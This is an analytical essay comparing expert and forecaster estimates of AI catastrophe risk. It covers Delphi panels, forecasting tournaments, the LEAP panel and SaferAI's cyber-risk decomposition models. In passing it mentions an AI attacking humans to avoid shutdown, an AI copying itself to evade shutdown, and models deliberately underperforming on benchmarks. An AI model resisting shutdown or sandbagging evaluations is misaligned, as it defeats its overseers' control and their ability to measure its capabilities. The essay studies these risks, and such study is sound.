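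On the cumulative reading, ordinary harms can add up to a catastrophe. Road crashes reach that level every year, killing more than a million people worldwide. One participant pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for a year, the loss would also be catastrophic, even in a future that was going well overall.

It is also unclear what the harm should be compared with. Hardly anyone has published criticism of the study, but Vasco Grilo raised this point in a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the post in which Slattery (2026) announced the results. Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of AI alone. If they would barely change, AI may simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. Some participants' comments support this suspicion. One participant, explaining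 a rating for the loss of a shared reality, cited the cost of the war in Ukraine and of trade wars. Another asked whether to measure total harm or the difference from a world without AI.

The response format may also have raised the smaller estimates. Even with mitigations, the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, including toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups than for others. Someone with no opinion who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels puts 20 on catastrophe. The bottom level was also almost useless for worldwide harm, because a single lawyer who files a brief full of invented cases can cost a client $10,000. This is a reason to distrust the 5% floor, though the format can't be the whole explanation, since AI researchers in the 2023 survey also divided 100% among five outcomes and gave the worst one only 9% on average.

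Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. He is obviously right about a 10% chance of a million deaths, but the study doesn't show that the experts think the chance is that high, because nobody asked them about deaths separately.

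### Whether the panel was unusually worried

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than other experts. Asking experts only about their own areas could make this worse, since someone who has spent years on bioweapons probably chose the subject because they found it alarming. The researchers preferred specialists to forecasters with a proven record because they thought generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart, which is a fair reason to trust the panel's ranking more than its percentages.

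The researchers note that their figures agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, to which 36 forecasters give a 25% chance. But that question covers only malfunctions, and 1,000 deaths are enough for an event to count. Forecasters give much lower figures for much larger disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert puts the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progresses rapidly. None of these questions is similar enough to the panel's to show how far off its estimates are.

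### How much mitigation would help

With pragmatic mitigations, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe fell by nearly half for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, to about 12% each. It also stayed at 12% for environmental harm, and at 11% for power centralisation and inequality. Among the leading risks, competitive dynamics had the steepest relative drop, from 16.6% to 7%.

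Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the scenario vague, so the experts had to decide for themselves which measures would achieve this. The researchers worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts didn't know. One participant imagined mandatory tests before release and controls on computing power. Another, writing about misalignment, attributed much of the improvement to slowing AI progress, which many governments would not call pragmatic. A third complained that "cost-effective" ruled out the spending that nuclear safety requires.

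The same people answered for both scenarios, and almost anyone would feel obliged to give a lower number for the one with mitigations. One participant noticed that their estimate had dropped by about five points and wondered how much of that came from a habit of shifting by round numbers. The panel evidently thinks moderate efforts would help but not be enough, though the size of the drop isn't an estimate of any actual policy's effect.

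### Why the risks can't be combined

Eighteen of the risks were each judged at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference. They never asked participants for the combined probability, and the risks are far from independent. Some overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so adding their probabilities would count the same disaster twice. Some risks also cause others. Several participants rated competition and governance failure as severe because they lead to unsafe systems, whose effects belong to other categories.

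The risks also depend on some of the same unknowns, above all on how capable AI becomes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be very dangerous, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 45% chance of causing a catastrophe. Otherwise each has a 1.25% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall:

0.20 × 45% + 0.80 × 1.25% = 10%

But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now

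0.20 × (1 − 0.55¹⁸) + 0.80 × (1 − 0.9875¹⁸) = 36%

That is less than half of the 85% calculated from the same 18 estimates. If all 18 catastrophes happened together or not at all, the figure would be 10%.

The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so the panel's averages imply a chance of at least 21.5% under business as usual. They therefore support the "at least a 10 per cent chance" that Michael Noetel, one of the study's leaders, gave in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), as long as "catastrophe" is understood to cover many different outcomes.

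## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

Forecasting tournaments usually reward participants for accuracy or for persuading others, whereas the Delphi panellists were not paid for accuracy. Tournament organisers also recruit superforecasters alongside the experts and ask everyone to write down their reasons. In a standing panel, the same people answer every month or so, which lets researchers track changes in each person's views.

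These features should discourage people from typing the first plausible number. But superforecasters earned their reputations mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a couple of years, and it is unclear whether that skill extends to questions about 2100.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, so its estimates are now historical. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reverses these figures to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which is more than the reversed total allows.

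The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would persuade others to change their views. The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed and revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
3. The organisers combined these into mixed teams, which repeated the process.
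4. Each team read another team's forecasts and reasons, and its members made their final revisions.

These were the final medians for AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
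| | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was about six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 35 times for 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and least about nuclear war. The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their estimate for AI.

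Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. A low probability of extinction can still justify a lot of spending, particularly if few people are working on the problem.

The superforecasters may have given lower estimates partly because they expected powerful AI to arrive later, but most of the disagreement seems to have been about what would happen after it arrived. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was therefore still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. These ratios are rough because the follow-up question was worded a little differently.

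The teams' written reasons support that reading. Sceptics thought killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, and humans would defend themselves. The other side listed several possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and argued that an AI might attack to avoid being shut down and would need to succeed only once.

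### How to reward a forecast about 2100

A prize paid in 2100 won't motivate many people, and nobody can collect one for correctly predicting extinction. As Astral Codex Ten points out, survival would also be poor evidence about who was right. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and humanity survives. The second forecaster gave survival a probability 1.027 times as high (99.62% ÷ 97%), so someone who had trusted the two equally would now favour the second by 50.7% to 49.3%.

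*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a method called reciprocal scoring. Organisers randomly divide proven forecasters into two separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer. They can score the predictions within days, even if the question is about a pandemic 25 years away.

The method is supposed to work because the other team contains similar people with access to the same evidence. If they are trying hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same. This is a game-theoretic equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own answer, but there are others. If everybody writes 1% because it is a convenient round number, nobody gains by writing anything else. Forecasters could also agree on an answer in advance. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers can set rules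 that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive, and they recommend treating the scores as an imperfect proxy for accuracy.

Shared error is harder to prevent. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team to say 1% will score best by predicting 1%. In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts, so they did not have to hide a minority view. But only the predictions could earn a reciprocal score, so dissenters got no reward for being right about 2100.

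The participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts also gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts. If skill at reciprocal scoring carries over to long-range accuracy, the lower figures deserve more weight.

That condition is doubtful, and the top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had been discussing forecasts with each other for years. They were no better at predicting the experts' answers. Some evidence links reciprocal scores to accuracy on short-range questions, but Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate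 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The results so far give no strong reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of discussion, with money for good arguments, hardly brought the two sides together, though the organisers had hoped they would. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed by the result. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

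The first of those findings can also be explained without bias. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it is far more capable than people should give ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. The overestimates are better evidence of bias, but they show only that worried participants misjudged their colleagues.

Participants had more mundane complaints. One recalled spending 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that people could adequately discuss such complicated subjects through written comments posted at different times. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A participant from the other camp,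 commenting on Astral Codex Ten, said that the worried people had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

Both men's complaints could be correct, since the organisers had divided participants into teams that had little contact with each other. But the release of GPT-4 didn't change many minds either. When the institute went back to a few participants afterwards, in May 2023, most kept their forecasts.

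### A longer argument between 22 people

In the institute's follow-up, the two sides had more time and discussed a single subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and included video calls as well as written discussion.

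The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A peaceful takeover by AI that left billions of people alive and prosperous but powerless would not count.

| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
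|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters and two experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
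| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The organisers chose people because they disagreed, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned experts. The gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore applies to these two selected groups, not to superforecasters and experts in general.

Even the concerned group's five-point drop had little to do with the debate. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain why they failed to converge.

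The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed mainly about how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

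Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a concerned person who starts at 25% and thinks that some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average has to equal the starting point, because otherwise the person should already have changed their estimate:

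0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups often differed on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour or new lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research.

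The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Because the period and the outcomes changed together, it is unclear which change mattered more. Several sceptics considered even their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

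### The standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, surveys its members monthly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives the panel's planned length as three years.

By repeating questions, LEAP can record recent changes in opinion, which a tournament that ended in 2022 could not. In spring 2026 it repeated a 2025 question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the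 superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half.

The panel's ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, focused on risk. For one question, participants estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

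Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians (62% × 25%) gives a probability of roughly 16% by 2031. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Military systems were the next most common answer.

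Experts in the same wave answered a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports their median answers under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
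|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts with different levels of worry agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first.

An overall figure would require a probability for each scenario, including the moderate one, and these probabilities can't be derived from the predicted vote shares in LEAP's first report.

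The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case and about 30% if progress is slow. Some respondents could hardly imagine a catastrophe in which AI played no part. If many experts attributed to AI any catastrophe in which it played a part, their estimates of AI's share include some wars and epidemics that might have happened anyway.

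Other questions in the wave concerned less deadly outcomes:

- **Cybercrime:** The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.
- **Authoritarian government:** With rapid progress, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.
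- **Government intervention:** Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the models were already out.

The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered AI's benefits and did not update the catastrophe estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The panel gave both its highest estimate of catastrophe and its most hopeful medical forecast for the rapid-progress scenario.

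### Comparing the panels

LEAP's 10% does not agree with the Delphi panel's estimates of 10% to 20% for many individual risks, despite the similar numbers. LEAP's figure is for 2100 and assumes rapid progress, while the Delphi panel's estimates extend only to 2030.

| Panel | Threshold | By when | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, highest-rated risk | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable intangible harm | 2030 | No additional measures against AI risk | 21.5% (mean) |
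| LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2031 | None | About 16% (from medians) |
| LEAP experts | More than 10% of humanity dead | 2030 | Slow or rapid progress | 0.08% or 1% (medians) |
| LEAP experts | More than 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | 2% or 10% (medians) |
| 2022 AI experts | More than 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | None | 12% (median) |
| 2022 superforecasters | More than 10% of humanity dead | 2100 | None | 2.13% (median) |

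The harm threshold can explain a very large difference in estimates. In one survey, LEAP's expert panel gave a 62% probability to the smaller harm event by 2050 and between 1% and 5%, depending on the scenario, to the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year. The first estimate is 12 to 62 times the second.

A longer horizon also raises the estimates. The LEAP experts' figure for 2100 is ten times their figure for 2030 with rapid progress, and 25 times with slow progress. This makes the Delphi result harder to explain, because the Delphi panel had the shorter horizon and still gave the higher numbers.

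LEAP's estimate for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and its estimate for 2030 is about 12 times as high. The Delphi scenarios instead varied how much effort people make to reduce the risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes its main results as applying "under current trajectories", which leaves each expert to decide how fast AI will improve. Delphi panellists who expected very fast progress and those who expected a slowdown were in effect answering different questions.

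Estimates also depend on who is asked. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' on the same question. This difference can't be attributed to expertise alone, because self-selection was stronger among the experts.

In the table's first two rows, $100 billion of damage meets either threshold, but LEAP's can also be met by 50 deaths, while the Delphi panel's takes a million. Any single event that met the Delphi panel's threshold for deaths or damage would therefore also meet LEAP's. Yet the Delphi panel gave a 21.5% probability to just one category of risk, while LEAP's experts gave about 16% to AI harm of every kind over a slightly longer period.

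The death threshold and the deadline can't explain that difference, since both should have made LEAP's figure higher. It could come from the Delphi study's inclusion of intangible and accumulated harm, its use of means, its answer format, or its possibly more worried members. The two panels differ in all of these ways, so we can't tell from the published figures how much each one contributed.

Between 2022 and 2026, the institute kept the threshold and the date but recruited different experts and added scenarios, so the fall from 12% to between 2% and 10% doesn't show that experts have become less worried. To separate these effects, the institute could give LEAP's members the Delphi question, showing a randomly chosen half only the threshold of a million deaths and the other half the full definition.

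## Estimating a catastrophe step by step

Most of the panels described so far estimated the probability of a whole disaster, which makes it hard to tell which assumptions produced the number. In decomposition, the organisers instead break a scenario into parts, experts estimate each part, and a model combines the estimates. If two experts disagree, anyone can check whether they differ over how many people would try an attack, how often an attempt would succeed or how much damage a successful attack would do.

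American regulators first estimated the risk of nuclear reactor accidents this way in 1975. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by the research organisation SaferAI, recounts that the study drew intense criticism and that the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident developed from such faults the same year. Breaking a risk into steps can therefore be useful even if the final estimate is poor. The method suits reactors better than AI, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system.

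### A worked example

Suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt a certain kind of cyberattack five times a year. An attack has four steps, and a group must complete all of them to cause any damage. Each step's probability assumes that the group has completed the steps before it. AI then makes the two middle steps easier:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (20 groups × 5) | 100 | 100 |
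| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Step 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Step 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 6.75% |
| Damage per success | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss a year | $600 million | $1.35 billion |

The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of the four steps, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3%. AI raises the probability of each of the two middle steps by half, so the expected loss rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

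The model also shows where attackers tend to fail, which a single estimate of the total loss would not. Step 2 is the second-hardest of the four without AI but the easiest with it, so a defender who had been relying on its difficulty should probably spend the money elsewhere.

### SaferAI's six steps

The method that Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published in December 2025 follows the same logic on a larger scale:

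1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The categories SaferAI used for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so the researchers kept a few that were realistic, historically common and likely to become worse with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parameters. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability of completing each step and the damage from a success.
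3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the value of every parameter if attackers made no significant use of AI. Past incidents supply most of the data, and a specialist reviews the result.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. So far these have been two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.
5. Ask experts how the parameters would change at different levels of AI capability. The change is the uplift.
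6. Combine everything in a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values.

Some scenarios have several routes to the same outcome rather than a single chain of steps. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances of success of 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance of success is that of the route the attacker picks.

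In the fifth step, experts read a description of a benchmark task and assume that attackers have a large language model (LLM) for which "this is the most advanced task that the LLM can solve". They then estimate "the corresponding value of the parameter". A model counts as solving a task only if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. Experts repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a curve linking benchmark results to risk. When a new AI model comes out, anyone can run the benchmark and read the risk off the curve without assembling another panel.

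The curve takes a lot of work, time and money to produce. For one scenario with ten parameters and five levels of capability, each expert must give 50 sets of answers in the IDEA format. SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks on a single scenario.

The simulation fits probability curves to each expert's answers. It then repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws one value for each parameter from that expert's curves, and calculates the expected annual loss. This produces a range of possible losses instead of a single number.

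That range shows how unsure the experts are about the average loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. In the worked example, even someone certain of the $600 million average should expect about one year in twenty to pass without a successful attack. A more serious limitation, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method probably underestimates the total risk when rare events cause much of the damage. They recommend modelling those events separately, and that separate model is the important one for studying catastrophes.

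### The Cybench pilot

Before building the full method, SaferAI tried the benchmark question on one step of one scenario. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, invited 20 specialists in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, but only seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were asked, so the estimates for the harder tasks came from five people.

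Participants estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with an AI model's help. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from an earlier study with professional forecasters. Participants then saw five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, participants had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise their answers.

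They estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%.

That second range is wide mainly because the participants had split into two discussion groups, which reached different conclusions. Group A's final answers on the fourth task were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both people in Group B said 33%. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems that isolated puzzles don't test.

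Discussion seems to have brought estimates closer within each group but not between the groups. One member of Group A went from 40% to 55% on the fourth task after hearing the others. With so few people, nobody can tell whether that was persuasion or conformity. If SaferAI had run only one of the groups, it would have reported a fairly narrow range without knowing that another group of similar experts would disagree.

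The participants also wanted details that the question left out, such as how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their answer with each new task because they knew the tasks were getting harder. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more hacking puzzles would not settle the disagreement, since the experts disagreed about what the puzzles imply for real crime. They recommended more uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI.

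### Three falsified estimates

The baseline estimates depend on a specialist noticing mistakes, so Murray and colleagues tested one of their reviewers. They changed three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario and rewrote the reasons to match. When they sent him the scenario, he objected to all three of the changed probabilities.

| | Original best guess | Falsified best guess | Reviewer's reaction |
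|---|---|---|---|
| First altered step | 50% | 85% | Too high, perhaps 60% |
| Second altered step | 70% | 90% | "A little high" |
| Third altered step | 90% | 25% | Not much of an obstacle to attackers |

The researchers took this as evidence that the review process works, at least for cyberattacks, but the evidence is weak, though encouraging. They had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, which ordinary reviewers have no reason to suspect. They also published his reactions only to the three falsified steps, so readers can't tell how often he objected to genuine ones. A reviewer who objected to half of all estimates at random would catch all three one time in eight. His second reaction is also ambiguous, because someone who finds 90% "a little high" may have 85% in mind, which is closer to the false figure than to the original.

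### What the cyber study found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the whole method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The work was so demanding that these experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented experts.

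In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline, with the largest increase for amateur phishing. A hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised expected losses further. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No one kind of parameter explained most of the increase, which came from more attackers, more attempts, better odds of success or more damage per attack, depending on the scenario. The AI models in the study are now more than a year old, so its "state of the art" estimates are a poor guide to today's risk.

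In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall is probably an artefact of the statistics. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the method fits a curve whose average is

average = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

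Suppose the baseline is most likely 10 attackers but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives an average of 23.5. A simulated expert then says that AI will raise the most likely number to 12, with a range of 5 to 20. The average falls to 12.2, even though the most likely number has risen, because the new range is much narrower. Murray and colleagues report that their simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow. Overconfident estimates can therefore make AI appear to reduce risk.

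The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't go above 100%.

The ransomware scenario is the only one that both human and simulated experts estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the model multiplied the estimates together, the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large with the humans' estimates as with the simulated experts'. The other eight scenarios depend entirely on simulated experts. If their estimates were similarly low there, the study understates the uplift in most of its results.

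The model also assumes that defenders don't respond to AI and that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards. Both assumptions raise the estimates. SaferAI had not compared any of the results with real incident data when it published them. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, which seems right. The comparisons between steps are more useful, since an error that affects every step equally would leave their order unchanged.

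### How errors multiply

If a scenario has six steps and every estimate is 25% too high, the result is about 3.8 times the true figure (1.25⁶). If every estimate is 25% too low, the result is about 0.18 of the true figure (0.75⁶). An expert who said 50% instead of 40% would be 25% too high, and nobody would call that expert incompetent, but six such overestimates would turn a $600 million loss into $2.3 billion.

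Errors in different directions partly cancel. If the six errors are independent and each is typically a factor of 1.25 in either direction, the typical error in the result is 1.25 raised to the square root of 6, or a factor of about 1.7. The main danger is a bias that all the estimates share, which Monte Carlo simulation can't correct because it uses only the uncertainty that the experts report.

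The uplift estimates could share a bias because each depends on a benchmark result. Benchmark results can be too low if the testers fail to bring out everything the AI model can do, or if the AI model deliberately underperforms, and all the estimates would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that a risk model that included this possibility would be more sensitive to it than to any other parameter.

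Dependence between the steps causes a different error. Suppose half the groups in the worked example are skilled and complete each step 80% of the time, and the other half complete each step 20% of the time. The average for every step is 50%, which suggests that 0.5⁴ = 6.25% of attempts get through all four. The true figure is

½ × 0.8⁴ + ½ × 0.2⁴ = 20.6%

A group that has completed the first step is probably one of the skilled ones, so its chance at the second step is 68%, not 50%. SaferAI asks experts to assume the previous step succeeded. This would solve the problem if they always adjusted their estimates accordingly, but that is a lot to ask of someone filling in 50 sets of answers.

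The method makes no such adjustment between the larger parameters. If an attack becomes more likely to succeed, more people will presumably attempt it. In the worked example, if the better odds attracted ten more groups, the expected loss with AI would be $2.0 billion instead of $1.35 billion. A model could include links like this, but someone would have to estimate them, and Jackson and colleagues count ten possible pairs among five parameters and 45 among ten. They write that most current models assume the parameters are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

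### How finely to divide a scenario

Experts in SaferAI's workshops said that narrow questions are easier to answer. Narrow questions are also more likely to match something a benchmark or incident report measures. Some older studies found that people judge a total more accurately by estimating its parts, though none of these studies concerned AI.

But every division forces the organisers to specify how the attack happens, and they will miss some of the possible routes. An expert who estimates the chance that "a group gets in somehow" can allow for routes nobody has thought of. In SaferAI's models, the chance of success by an unlisted route is zero. If the criminals in the worked example could also fall back on an unlisted route with a 1% chance of success, the true loss without AI would be $794 million, and the model's estimate would be almost a quarter too low.

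Experts may also picture different routes without realising it. Suppose one expert imagines an attack that is easy to start and hard to finish, with a 90% chance of success at the first step and 10% at the second, while another imagines the opposite. Each believes the whole attack has a 9% chance. But if an analyst averages their answers step by step, each step gets 50% and the whole attack gets 25%. SaferAI avoids this by drawing all the values in each run from the same expert, which gives 9%. This method doesn't help when a single expert imagines different routes at different steps.

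The most serious criticism appeared in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. One commenter suspected that asking cybersecurity experts directly for the expected damage would give better estimates than multiplying dozens of narrow answers. Experts who consider the whole question can allow for feedback that the model leaves out: profitable crimes attract more attackers, defenders spend more when they lose more, the easiest victims run out, and governments step in if losses become intolerable. He also thought it was a bad sign if experts agreed on the steps but not on the total, because they must then disagree with the organisers' model, and using only their narrow answers hides this.

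SaferAI replied that experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so if asked a broad one, each might estimate a different scenario. It also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a total alone can't show. But it conceded that combining the answers in the model may lose any accuracy gained by asking narrow questions. It later said it hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to check the narrow ones, but has lacked the time and money.

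SaferAI has the better case on what to do about the risk, because choosing which defence to strengthen requires estimates of the individual steps. But the commenter is more convincing on the size of the risk. Anyone deciding whether the total is tolerable should at least ask the same experts for a direct estimate, which would add only one question to the 50. If the model's estimate was $600 million and the experts' was $5 billion, the organisers would know that they had left out something important.

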